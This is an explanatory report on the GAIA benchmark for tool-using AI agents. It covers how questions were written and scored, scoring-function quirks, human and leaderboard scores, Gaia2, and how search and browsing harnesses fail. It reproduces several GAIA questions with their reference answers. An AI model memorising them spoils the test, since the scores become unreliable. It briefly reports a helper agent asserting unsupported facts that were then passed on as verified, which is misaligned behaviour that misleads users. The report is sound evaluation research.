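# GAIA and tool-using AI agents: what the benchmark measures and how accuracy depends on search and browsing

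## Tool-using agents and the GAIA benchmark in brief

GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, is a benchmark, a fixed set of 466 questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. The questions have short factual answers, and most require looking something up on the web, opening a file or running a calculation. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, presented it as a test of everyday assistance rather than expert knowledge. The team came from Meta, Hugging Face (a company that hosts open AI models and datasets) and AutoGPT, an early agent project.

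One of the easier example questions in the GAIA paper asks how many people enrolled in a trial that studied the bacterium H. pylori in people with acne between January and May 2018, going by the figure on the NIH website. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps a public register of trials, so someone with a browser can find the right entry and read off the answer, which is 90.

### How a language model becomes an agent

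A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If someone asks it how many people enrolled in an obscure acne trial, it has no way to check the trial register, so it can only produce a number that its training makes likely.

Developers get around this by giving the model tools. The model's instructions describe each tool and the format for requesting it. When the model outputs a request in that format, known as a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which still tests on GAIA, gives its agents five tools: Google search, web page content extraction, code execution, image analysis and audio parsing. A search tool returns a ranked list of links with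 short extracts, while a browsing tool opens a page so that the model can read it, scroll or click.

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result and choosing the next step, until it gives an answer. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this loop that researchers still build on. The model's context at step t, written cₜ, contains the question, its actions so far, and the observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. Without ReAct, the agent picks its next action from a set A of external actions, such as searching. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is language, so the model can also write a line or two of free-form reasoning, called a thought. A thought is added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and later steps can use it, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation.

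On the acne trial question, a run might go as follows. The model writes that it needs the trial's record, then calls the search tool with the disease, the bacterium and the year. The tool returns ten links. The model writes that the third looks like the NIH register, calls the browsing tool to get the text of the entry, writes that the enrollment field is 90, and answers 90. If the third link leads to a different trial, the agent can note the mismatch in its next thought and search again.

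The original ReAct experiments, run on a Google model called PaLM-540B, had mixed results. The only tool was a crude Wikipedia interface that returned the first five sentences of an article or the next sentence containing a given phrase. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with ReAct. But 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that found nothing useful, and 47% were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same step. Combining ReAct with reasoning without tools gave the best results.

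The loop also explains why agents are expensive. Each step adds text to the context, and the model processes the whole context again at the next step. An agent that takes in 5,000 tokens at each of 20 steps ends with 100,000 tokens in its context, but has processed about a million in total. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents often consume hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run. Providers charge by the token, and in September 2025 a million input tokens cost $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 with Claude Opus 4.1. This is the reason for token budgets, which limit how much an agent may read and write on one question. Some developers shorten the context instead. *DeReAct* (2026), which builds on ReAct, includes a GAIA-specific prompt that has a model condense the earlier context, the last command and its result into a running summary.

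In this report, the harness is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs many models and harnesses on the same benchmarks and records the cost. They call the harness a "scaffold", as many papers do, and use "harness" for the program that launches the agents and scores them. This report calls that program the evaluation framework.

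### Why the questions are easy for people

In 2023, Mialon and colleagues thought it was a mistake to replace benchmarks that models had mastered with harder exams, which was the usual response. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and people without specialist training scored 34.5%, so the questions that were difficult for humans were evidently not the ones that were difficult for models. Harder exams are also harder to mark. Few people can judge a long proof, and using a model as the marker requires one stronger than the system being tested.

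GAIA's tasks are meant to be simple to understand, tedious to carry out and trivial to check. The GAIA paper compares them to proof of work, in which a computer must do work on a problem whose solution anyone can verify quickly. Reaching an answer takes a chain of steps, any of which can go wrong, and question writers had to make sure that the answer did not already appear on the web in plain text. People took about 6 minutes to answer the simplest questions and about 17 minutes to answer the most complex.

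Mialon and colleagues also argue that general AI depends on being as robust as an average person on questions like these, and that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research. This conclusion is less well supported. Every question is in English, and many include so much detail, to rule out a second correct answer, that the team concedes they look unnatural. A real user would ask something vaguer. An agent that does well on GAIA has shown that it can accurately carry out a long series of steps when the question is detailed enough to guide it. That ability is valuable but much narrower than general intelligence.

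### The scores, 2023 to 2026

Mialon and colleagues estimate human accuracy on GAIA at 92%, based on the annotators who checked the questions, and report 15% for GPT-4 with plugins, as ChatGPT's add-on tools were then called. The 15% overstates what GPT-4 could do without human help, because the researchers chose the plugins by hand to suit each question. AutoGPT running on GPT-4, which selected its own tools, did no better than GPT-4 with no tools. In the results file that GAIA's maintainers published, AutoGPT answered 8 of the 165 questions in the validation set, the part whose answers are public, correctly (4.8%), and GPT-4 with no tools answered 10 (6.1%).

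Better harnesses raised scores within months. The same file lists GPT-4 Turbo without tools at 9.7% in November 2023. Two agents did much better: FRIDAY, built on GPT-4 Turbo, reached 34.5% in January 2024, and AgentIM reached 40.0% in May. The underlying model may have had minor updates in between, but hardly enough to quadruple the score. By December 2024 the top entry was h2oGPTe, from the software company H2O.ai, which scored 63.6% using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

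OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), published on 2 February 2025, presented Deep Research, an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes browsing before it writes a report. OpenAI trained the agent's model, a version of o3, by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks. Deep Research scored 67.36% on GAIA with one attempt per question and 72.57% with a method that draws on 64 attempts. The previous best in OpenAI's comparison, 63.64%, matches the h2oGPTe entry at all three difficulty levels, so the scores in that comparison are from the validation set.

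Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) appeared two days later. The team had given itself 24 hours to build an open equivalent and reported 55% on GAIA using OpenAI's o1. That was higher than the 46% of Magentic-One, Microsoft's open agent, but lower than the score of OpenAI's Deep Research. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*, the team considered the agent's browser handling the main area left to improve.

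The test set is more demanding, with 301 questions whose answers the maintainers keep private. The start-up Trase led it with 35.55% in September 2024 and later reached 66.78%, according to *Trase tops Hugging Face leaderboard again*, published by its investor Red Cell Partners. Scores then climbed quickly, and a list that Steel.dev updated on 16 April 2026 shows two systems tied at 92.36%, one from Alibaba Cloud, and half a dozen more above 90%. Nearly all of them combine models from several companies, and Alibaba's uses six model families.

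CustomGPT.ai Research Lab set the current record on GAIA's official leaderboard on 3 June 2026, with 93.36%. That is 281 of the 301 questions, three more than the systems it overtook. The company's own account, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports 91 of 93 at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3, the hardest. The system uses Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images and OpenAI models where they help, and the company trained no model of its own. The project cost about $30,000 over five months, including $7,000 to run the models.

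CustomGPT.ai attributes the result to its harness, which checks every intermediate output and has seven fallback methods for fetching a web page that fails to load. That is plausible, but the company sells agents, and its account does not include a run of the same models in a plainer harness, which would be needed to show that the harness made the difference. The company does caution that a strong GAIA score does not mean artificial general intelligence.

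Searches up to early December 2026 found no newer top entry on the leaderboard. The developers of *Agents-A1*, an open model of roughly 35 billion parameters, report a higher score of 96.0 outside the leaderboard, but the meaning of such a score depends on whether it comes from the private questions or the 165 whose answers anyone can download. The newest frontier models from the large laboratories seem to have no GAIA scores. Evaluators have largely stopped using GAIA. The test list in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that scores new models, does not include it, and Princeton has paused adding new models to HAL. Researchers who design agents still use it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, from October 2026, includes tests on all 165 validation questions and on GAIA2, a separate benchmark in which an assistant carries out requests inside simulated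 applications that change while it works.

### What a GAIA score is made of

Princeton University ran all its GAIA tests on the validation set. Its *HF Open Deep Research* reports that Hugging Face's open agent scored 62.8% with GPT-5, for about $360. The best GAIA result in Princeton's *HAL* is 74.5%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a different, general-purpose harness, for $178. That is about 12 points higher at half the cost, but because both the model and the harness changed, these two results don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

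*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) tests different models in the same research agent and reports scores of 61.8% with GPT-4o, 67.9% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice of model changed the score by about 11 points, though all three models were already old when the paper came out. The leaderboard record is another 20 points higher, but it was set on different questions, with several newer models and a harness that took five months to build.

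GAIA also mixes searching with file reading and arithmetic, so some of the evidence on search has to come from elsewhere, chiefly BrowseComp, OpenAI's 2025 set of 1,266 questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes these questions as challenging to solve but with short answers that are easy to verify. The question is how much of a score like 93% is due to each of four factors: the model, its search and browsing tools, the number of calls and tokens it may use, and the way it was tested.

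## What GAIA questions ask for and how answers are scored

A GAIA score is the percentage of questions on which an agent's short answer matches the reference answer. Its meaning depends on how people wrote and checked the questions and on what the scoring software counts as a match.

### How annotators write and check a question

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data. Each annotator started from one or more "sources of truth", such as a Wikipedia article or an attached spreadsheet, and wrote a question whose answer was a number or a few words. The answer had to be absent from the web in plain text and stay the same over time. The team recommended combining several sources for harder questions.

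The Level 3 example in the GAIA paper requires combining public facts that an agent is unlikely to find together on one page. It starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut and the NASA astronaut group that person belonged to. It then has to find which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and give that member's surname and time in minutes. The reference answer is "White; 5876".

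In 2023, the researchers tested the plain-text rule by typing the questions into a search engine and looking for the answer on the first page of results. They found it for 7.4% of Level 1 questions, or about 11 of them, and for none at Levels 2 and 3.

Two more annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 drafts, both agreed with the question's writer on 55%, one agreed on 27%, and neither did on 18%. The team counted a draft as valid if both agreed, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. By that standard, 68% of the drafts, or about 424, were valid as written. The team repaired the others where it could and dropped the rest. The final set has 466 questions, so roughly 40 must be repaired drafts or questions that the team wrote itself.

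Most of the faults were ambiguities that the question's author had missed. For example, a question might rely on a web page without giving the date of the version, when other versions lead to a different answer. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took two hours of annotator time, including checks and repairs, and they doubt that anyone could automate the work without making the questions duller. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reduced the human labor by having a language model propose three close variants of each validation question and an AI agent called Co-Sight answer them, which produced 378 new questions. This makes it easy to get new questions that no model has memorized, but any mistake that Co-Sight made and nobody caught is now a reference answer.

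Changes to the web are a harder problem than ambiguity. Mialon and colleagues preferred sources that seemed likely to last, but still expected GAIA to decay as pages disappeared. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist that recommends freezing the test environment at release and advises against relying on websites that keep changing. GAIA could follow that advice only by giving up the open web, which is most of what it tests.

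*GAIA-Verified*, a July 2026 audit of all 165 validation questions by a developer with the username anivenu, found 27 of them (16.4%) defective. Nine had a wrong reference answer that the developer could correct, and the other 18 could not be fixed. In most cases the web source had changed, or the question, read literally, led to a different answer from the reference. Annotator error was less common. This is one person's judgement, but anivenu published the evidence for every verdict, and users had already reported several wrong answers on the dataset's Hugging Face discussion board.

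Outsiders can't audit the 301 test questions in the same way because the answers are private. If the test set had defects at the same rate as the audited questions, about 49 questions would be faulty, and an agent that missed only those would score about 84%. The leaderboard record is 93.36%, so either the test set has fewer defects, or the audit was strict, or agents often give the official answer even when the question is faulty.

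### Levels, splits and capabilities

Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels, guided by how many steps and tools the annotator needed. The table gives the approximate limits for each level, the question counts, and the results of the human checks.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose limits | No tools, or one tool and at most 5 steps | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, combining tools | Any number of steps and tools |
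| All questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Validation set | 53 | 86 | 26 |
| Test set | 93 | 159 | 49 |
| Drafts valid as written | 75% | 68% | 47% |
| Human score on valid drafts | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Average human time | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |

The limits really are loose, as the acne trial question shows. It is a Level 1 question, so it should take no more than five steps, but its annotator recorded eight:

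1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Click the top link.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
4. Open the "Clinical Trials" results.
5. Click the matching trial.
6. Check its dates.
7. Open the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to the enrollment figure.

The annotator used only a web browser and took eight minutes. Someone who went straight to the trial register would need fewer steps, and an agent might manage with one search and one page fetch. The step count describes one person's route, and the team also used its own judgement when assigning levels. It could put a question with fewer than 10 steps at Level 3 if the web navigation was complicated. The levels still sort questions by difficulty reasonably well, since people took longer and made more mistakes at each higher level, and the models of 2023 also did worse.

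The actual split differs by one question from the 166 validation and 300 test questions announced in the paper. Researchers mostly use the validation set because they can score it themselves, which is the reason *SCOPE* (2025) gives. On the dataset card, GAIA's maintainers ask users not to repost questions from either set where web crawlers could copy them. They have also closed the validation leaderboard, describing it on the leaderboard page as "no longer informative".

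The annotators listed the tools they had used, and Mialon and colleagues grouped these into capabilities. Web browsing is the most common, and 355 of the 466 questions (76%) need it. Coding, which includes using a calculator, is needed for 154 questions, while 138 need the agent to handle images, audio or video, and 129 need it to read files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. The counts overlap because many questions need more than one capability. Only 32 questions are in the category for tasks that a language model can do without tools.

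This count groups search engines and browsers together as "web browsing", so it doesn't show how many questions need a search tool, a browsing tool or both. It also reflects the tools people used, and a model may not need the same ones. In 2023, GPT-4 without tools got a few of the browsing questions right, mostly because it remembered facts that the annotators had looked up. Still, if every question needed the tools its annotator used, an agent with no web access could score at most 24%. NEAR AI's *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)*, a repackaged copy of the public questions, warns that scores mostly reflect whether an agent has working search and page fetching. That seems right for weak agents, but it can't explain differences between agents that all have good web access.

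### The scoring rule, step by step

GAIA's standard prompt tells the model to end its output with a fixed phrase followed by the answer. It also tells the model to write numbers without commas or units, and strings without articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise. The evaluation framework passes the final answer to the scoring function, a short Python program that Hugging Face hosts with the leaderboard. The function uses quasi exact match, meaning that the answer has to equal the reference after some simple clean-up.

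The scoring function chooses one of three kinds of comparison based on the reference answer. If Python can convert the reference to a number, the function compares numbers. Otherwise, if the reference contains a comma or semicolon, it compares lists. In all other cases, it compares strings.

When the reference answer is a number, the scoring function removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, converts the rest to a number and checks whether the two are exactly equal. The GAIA paper's Level 2 example includes a photo of a pint of ice cream and asks how many percent its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The reference answer is +4.6. An agent that answers "4.6%" is marked correct, because 4.6 equals +4.6 once the percent sign is removed. An answer of 4.58 would fail, and so would "4.6 percent", because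 the function can't convert text containing a word and substitutes infinity, which never equals the reference.

For string answers, the scoring function deletes all spaces and punctuation from both the submitted answer and the reference answer and changes them to lower case. Another example in the paper asks for the city where a set of Vietnamese specimens ended up, and the reference answer is "Saint Petersburg". The answer "saint petersburg." passes because both become "saintpetersburg", but "St. Petersburg" becomes "stpetersburg" and fails.

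When the reference answer is a list, the scoring function splits both answers at every comma and semicolon. They must have the same number of items, and each item must match the one in the same position. The function compares numbers as before, and for text it ignores spaces and capitals but keeps punctuation. In the astronaut question, the reference "White; 5876" splits into two items. The answer "White; 5,876" gives the right person and the right number of minutes, but the comma splits it into three items, so the function marks it wrong.

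The comma may come from an earlier wording of the question. In the November 2023 version of the paper, Mialon and colleagues included an instruction to use commas as thousands separators in the astronaut question, but the version they published at a conference in 2024 omits it. An agent that followed the 2023 wording would have lost the point.

According to the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, a benchmark that compares whole strings should accept equivalent wording, but an agent that ignores a stated answer format has truly failed. By that standard, "St. Petersburg" is a failure because the question asked for a city name without abbreviations. Marking "White; 5,876" wrong is a scoring error, at least under the 2023 wording.

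There are a few other oddities:

- A reference number written with a comma becomes a list, as NEAR AI points out. If the reference were 1,250, the function would look for the two items 1 and 250, and would reject the answer 1250.
- The current function does not ignore "a", "an" and "the". The version it replaced did, as the code change in gregmialz, in *Update scorer.py*, shows. According to anivenu, two validation answers include an article, which the standard prompt forbids, so an agent that obeys the prompt fails both.
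- Deleting spaces can let a wrong answer through. A user pointed out in amedhat, in *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, that one validation question is about where the spaces in a text belong, so copying the text from the question unchanged earns the point. One of the maintainers agreed that the team had missed this.

These cases affect only a handful of questions, but only a few questions now separate the leading systems. NEAR AI advises developers to copy the function with its bugs so their scores remain comparable with published ones. Some evaluators instead use a language model to judge the answers, which accepts more variation in format but produces a different kind of score.

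The scoring function gives no partial credit and penalizes wrong answers no more than missing ones. Without web access, GPT-4 replied to the example question that it was "unable to provide" the city, and it scored the same as if it had named the wrong one. An agent can therefore only gain by guessing when it doesn't know the answer, but most people don't want an assistant to do that.

### What the 92% human score measures

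The human score is the share of correct answers from the two annotators who checked each draft, counting only valid questions. For a question to be valid, at least one of the two had to agree with its author, so the pair scored either 50% or 100% on each one, and the average could not fall below 50%.

Let p be the share of valid questions that both checkers got right. The average score is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = (1 + p) / 2.

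Setting this equal to 0.92 gives p = 0.84, so both people were right on about 84% of the valid questions and one of them was wrong on the other 16%. By the same calculation, both were right on 88% of valid questions at Level 1, 84% at Level 2 and 75% at Level 3.

The paper's other figures imply a slightly lower score. If both checkers agreed with the author on 55% of the drafts and 68% of the drafts were valid, then p is 55/68, or 81%, and the human score should be about 90%. Rounding accounts for only part of the gap, and Mialon and colleagues don't explain the rest.

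Counting only valid questions also leaves out sound questions that both checkers got wrong. How much this inflates the score depends on how people's mistakes are spread. If all questions are equally hard and each checker is independently right with probability q, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)² = q(2 − q). The expected score on the remaining questions is q divided by q(2 − q), or 1/(2 − q). Under these assumptions, a score of 0.92 gives a q of about 0.913, so the restriction adds less than one percentage point.

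The inflation is larger if mistakes are concentrated in a few hard questions. A question that each person has an even chance of getting right would be dropped a quarter of the time, and would average 67% when it was kept. A lower bound for human accuracy is 68.5%, the rate at which checkers matched the author's answer across all 623 drafts, including the flawed ones. That is certainly too low, because it counts errors caused by badly worded questions. The true figure is probably around 90%.

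The human score is also not that of an average person. The people who wrote and checked the questions all worked from the United States, and the paper lists 61% of them as having a bachelor's degree, 26% a master's and 17% a PhD. They were also paid and had time to be careful.

The record of 93.36% is weak evidence that agents are better than people at these tasks. It exceeds the human score by about four questions out of 301, and people were scored on the valid drafts, not on those 301 questions. It is safer to conclude that the best systems make about as many mistakes as careful, educated people.

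### What GAIA does not test

GAIA scores only the final answer, so an agent that guesses correctly earns the same point as one that finds the evidence. Developers can submit the agent's reasoning trace, the record of its steps, but Mialon and colleagues left it out of the score because many routes lead to the right answer and they saw no simple way to grade them.

Other researchers have since graded the steps. The TRAIL dataset includes 117 runs of Hugging Face's open research agent on GAIA, in which experts marked each error. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which uses these runs to test automated judges, counts 570 errors in them, or almost five per run. The experts rated 270 of these errors as high-impact. A final-answer score does not show any of the errors directly.

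GAIA questions also never require an agent to do anything on the web beyond clicking, such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting, because Mialon and colleagues did not want test runs to spam real websites. A mistake on GAIA therefore lowers the agent's score but does no harm, whereas an agent that can send messages or spend money can make mistakes that are hard to undo.

The questions are all in English and often depend on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues estimate that 80% of the world's people don't speak English and that about half of the web is in other languages, so a GAIA score gives little idea of how useful an agent would be to most people.

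GAIA also leaves out vague requests, because every question needs exactly one correct answer. A good assistant might respond to an incomplete request by citing several sources, choosing the most reliable one or asking what the user meant, and quasi exact match can't grade any of these responses.

### How Gaia2 fills some of the gaps

In September 2025, a Meta team including Mialon and Thomas Scialom, who both co-wrote the GAIA paper, released a successor called Gaia2. It runs on a simulation platform called Agents Research Environments, and *ARE* (2025), a paper named after the platform, first described the benchmark. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

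Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated smartphone instead of the web. The phone has 12 apps, including email, a calendar, contacts, shopping and cabs, which together offer 101 tools. It comes in ten versions, each with a fictional user and 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of invented data. Because the phone is simulated, agents can send messages and make bookings without affecting real people.

Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios to test five capabilities. The scenarios for two of these, searching and carrying out a series of actions, resemble ordinary agent tests. The ambiguity scenarios contain impossible, contradictory or unclear requests, and the agent should ask for clarification. In the adaptability scenarios, something changes during the task, such as a friend replying to suggest a different time. The time scenarios have deadlines. In one, the agent must message colleagues about a cab and order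 one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a slow agent can miss the deadline.

Another 320 scenarios, which bring the total to 1,120, are modified versions of existing ones. Half add noise, such as irrelevant emails and tools that fail at random. In the other half, separate agents replace some of the apps, and the main agent has to complete tasks by messaging them.

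The scoring differs as well. Froger and colleagues distinguish read actions, such as opening an email, from write actions, such as sending one. The agent can read freely, but software compares every write action with a list the annotators prepared. The software requires an exact match for things like contact IDs, uses a language model to judge free text, and checks that the actions came in a valid order and on time. On 450 hand-labelled runs, this method matched the human verdict 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. It still doesn't grade the agent's reasoning, but it catches an agent that reaches the right result after emailing the wrong person.

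Early results suggest that the skills GAIA leaves out were much harder for the models of the time. The table shows some of the September 2025 scores from Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, all obtained with the same simple harness.

| Model | Overall | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 42.1% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 18.2% | 26.2% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
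| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 37.8% | 60.6% | 27.3% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

The words in brackets after GPT-5 are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Of the four skills shown, every model did best on search, the part closest to GAIA. The table leaves out carrying out a series of actions, on which GPT-5 (minimal) and Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher than on search. With more reasoning, GPT-5 improved at everything except the time scenarios, where it fell from 5.2% to zero, presumably because the deadlines passed while it was thinking. GAIA has no time limit, so an agent loses no points for spending half an hour on a question.

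These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reasonably describes GAIA as a test of retrieval and Gaia2 as a test of acting in a chaotic world. Gaia2's search scenarios cover only what is stored on the phone, with questions such as which city most of the user's friends live in. Of the two, only GAIA tests whether an agent can find the right page among billions, some of them out of date or blocked to automated visitors.

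## How an agent searches and browses its way to an answer

Whether an agent answers a GAIA question correctly usually depends on the steps before its final answer. The astronaut question in the GAIA paper, for example, takes about seven steps, and a mistake at almost any of them still leads to a plausible answer.

### One question, seven steps

The question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of the smaller-looking one's group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The agent's context begins with GAIA's standard prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the question itself. From there, a run might go like this:

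1. **Find the picture.** The model sends the search tool a query such as "Astronomy Picture of the Day 2006 January 21". The tool returns ten links with titles and extracts, which the harness adds to the context. The site's page addresses contain the date, so a model that remembers the pattern can skip this search. The main risk is opening the page for the wrong day.
2. **Identify the smaller astronaut.** The model asks the browsing tool for the page. The text that comes back explains that Pete Conrad photographed Alan Bean on the Moon and that Bean's helmet reflects Conrad. A text-only tool drops the photograph, so the model has to infer that the reflected man is the one who looks smaller. An agent that picks Bean will search the wrong group and end up with William Anders, who flew once, for about six days.
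3. **Find Conrad's group.** The model searches for Conrad's name and "NASA astronaut group". One of the extracts probably contains the answer, Group 2, but the other nine results enter the context as well.
4. **List the members.** The browsing tool returns a page on Group 2, which had nine members. If the tool cuts long pages short, some names may be missing without the model noticing.
5. **Collect the times.** The agent can look for one table or open nine biographies. Several of these are very long on Wikipedia, so reading all nine in full would probably add more than 100,000 tokens. Ed White's only flight lasted 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes. A source that rounds to the nearest hour is no use here.
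6. **Compare them.** This needs no tool, but the model has to remember that the question excludes anyone who never flew. Elliot See died in a plane crash before his first mission, and a careless agent would answer "See; 0".
7. **Convert and format.** The sum is 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876. The model writes the surname, a semicolon and the number, and loses the point if it adds a thousands comma.

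Only four of these steps are web lookups. The others involve interpreting a caption, applying an exclusion and doing arithmetic, and better search would not help with them.

### Search results and page text

A search tool uses the fewest tokens when it returns only links and extracts. Ten results take up roughly a thousand tokens, and occasionally they are all an agent needs. When Mialon and colleagues asked GPT-4 where a set of Vietnamese specimens ended up, it put most of the question's wording into a Bing query. It got its answer from the title of one result, which described a catalogue of specimens "deposited in the Zoological Institute, St. Petersburg". Search results alone are unlikely to answer the astronaut question, because a title or extract would have to compare the nine members of Group 2.

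For most questions, the agent has to open a page. The simplest browsing tool downloads the page and converts it to plain text, which can be a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long. This works for the acne trial question, where the answer is one field in a register entry. The tool drops pictures and often anything the page loads by script, so it can't read the label in the ice cream question.

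Some harnesses combine searching and browsing, so that every search also opens every result. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a version of ReAct that added up to 10,000 characters from each of ten pages to the context. At the usual four characters per token, each search could add 25,000 tokens, and eight such searches would fill the 200,000-token context of OpenAI's o3. The paper equates 10,000 characters with about 1,000 tokens, which looks too low because the agent ran out of context within ten searches on most questions.

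The team's own harness, SLIM, keeps search and browsing separate. Its browsing tool takes an address and a query, splits the page into sections and returns the one whose wording best matches the query. On the astronaut question, an agent could query each biography for "time in space" and read nine short passages. In a small BrowseComp trial with o4-mini, a version of the tool that took no query raised token use from about 1.2 million to 1.9 million per question without improving accuracy. Because the tool matches by wording, it might return the wrong passage if a page says "mission duration" instead.

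### Summaries and text browsers

Another way to keep the context short is to have a second model read the pages and pass on a summary. A harness called Search-o1 does this for all the results of each search. The agent sees little text, but the second model's reading still adds to the cost. On GAIA's 103-question text-only subset with o3, Yen and colleagues found that Search-o1, with a limit of 50 turns, used 110 search and page-opening operations and cost 53 cents per question. SLIM used 24 operations and cost 48 cents per question, and it answered more questions correctly.

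Summaries suit questions about a single fact on a long page. They are riskier when the agent has to count entries or notice an exception, because it can't see what the summary left out or made up. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, annotated errors in 2,790 runs on GAIA, BrowseComp and a third benchmark. In one BrowseComp run, a helper agent reported that a historian had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad, though the log contained no searches to support this. The main agent repeated the claim as verified, and the final answer happened to be right.

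A text browser gives the agent more control. The search agent in Hugging Face's open research system can visit a page, scroll up and down, find a phrase, jump to its next occurrence and look for archived copies. Each call returns one screen of text, which uses few tokens, but a long page can take many calls, and the model processes the earlier screens again each time. Archived copies matter for questions tied to a date, such as the ice cream question, which relies on Wikipedia's content from 2020. For that question, the agent also needs a separate image tool to read the label.

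### Screenshots and search run by the provider

Other agents operate an ordinary browser from screenshots. The model receives a picture of the window and replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the harness then sends a new picture. A screenshot typically uses about a thousand tokens or more, so a ten-click route uses about ten thousand or more, even if the pages contain little text. But the agent can use maps, video players and menus that plain text leaves out. GAIA's annotators listed Google Street View and YouTube among their tools, and a text-only agent can answer a question that depends on them only if someone has described the scene in words. Screenshots would be a slow way to read the nine biographies in the astronaut question.

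*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of browser-operating agents, including one from OpenAI, on the same tasks to find where they diverge. For every agent, the first error most often came when inspecting what was on the page. Two of the smaller models, Fara and UI-TARS, also resorted to a new search in 30% of the cases where they went wrong.

Model providers also sell built-in search. When the model requests a search, the provider's servers run it and put the results straight into the model's context. This saves the developer from building a search tool and works for most questions that depend on public text, but it makes costs and failures harder to trace. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the Level 1 and 2 validation questions and found that the logs did not always show provider-run tool usage,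 so the token cost of a search could only be estimated.

In Starace's tests, one such service conflicted with the harness. Anthropic's page-fetching tool opens only addresses that are already in the context. When the evaluation framework trimmed old search results to save space, it also deleted their addresses, so the tool rejected the model's requests. Starace lost 314 of 6,255 planned runs to this problem, all of them with Claude models. The harness that used its own browser had no such failures.

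Outside researchers often see even less of what finished commercial products do. *SGR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, includes a manual audit of 176 runs, all from command-line agents, because the commercial products did not expose enough of their intermediate steps.

### Where runs go wrong

The most detailed counts of search failures come from BrowseComp, whose answers are harder to find than most of GAIA's. Yen and colleagues used simple rules and a language model given the correct answers to label failures in o3's runs with four harnesses at roughly similar cost. A run can have several faults, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

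| Harness | Correct | Unfocused searches | Fixated on one wrong candidate | Answer retrieved but ignored | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, opening every result | 7.0% | 44.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Search-o1 | 48.3% | 33.7% | 9.3% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Hugging Face open agent | 20.0% | 58.7% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| SLIM | 56.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 30.7% | 27.7% |

Bad queries are common in every row. In one run, the question was about a Kenyan actor with a child born in the United States, but the agent ran dozens of searches on Filipina actresses, with queries as broad as "child born in the United States". An agent can also replace the task with an easier one. The *SGR-Bench* audit has a category for this, which covers dropping a required condition or giving a rough summary when the question requires an exhaustive search. Skipping the rule about astronauts who never flew would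 be a small example.

The fifth column suggests that finding a page is often not enough. The harnesses that searched longest were the most likely to retrieve the correct answer and not use it. These figures may be too high because the check, as the paper describes it, only tests whether the reference answer appears in the tool output, so it could count some runs that ended correctly. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart of BrowseComp, many failures also came after the agent had retrieved relevant evidence and then lost track of candidates or conditions.

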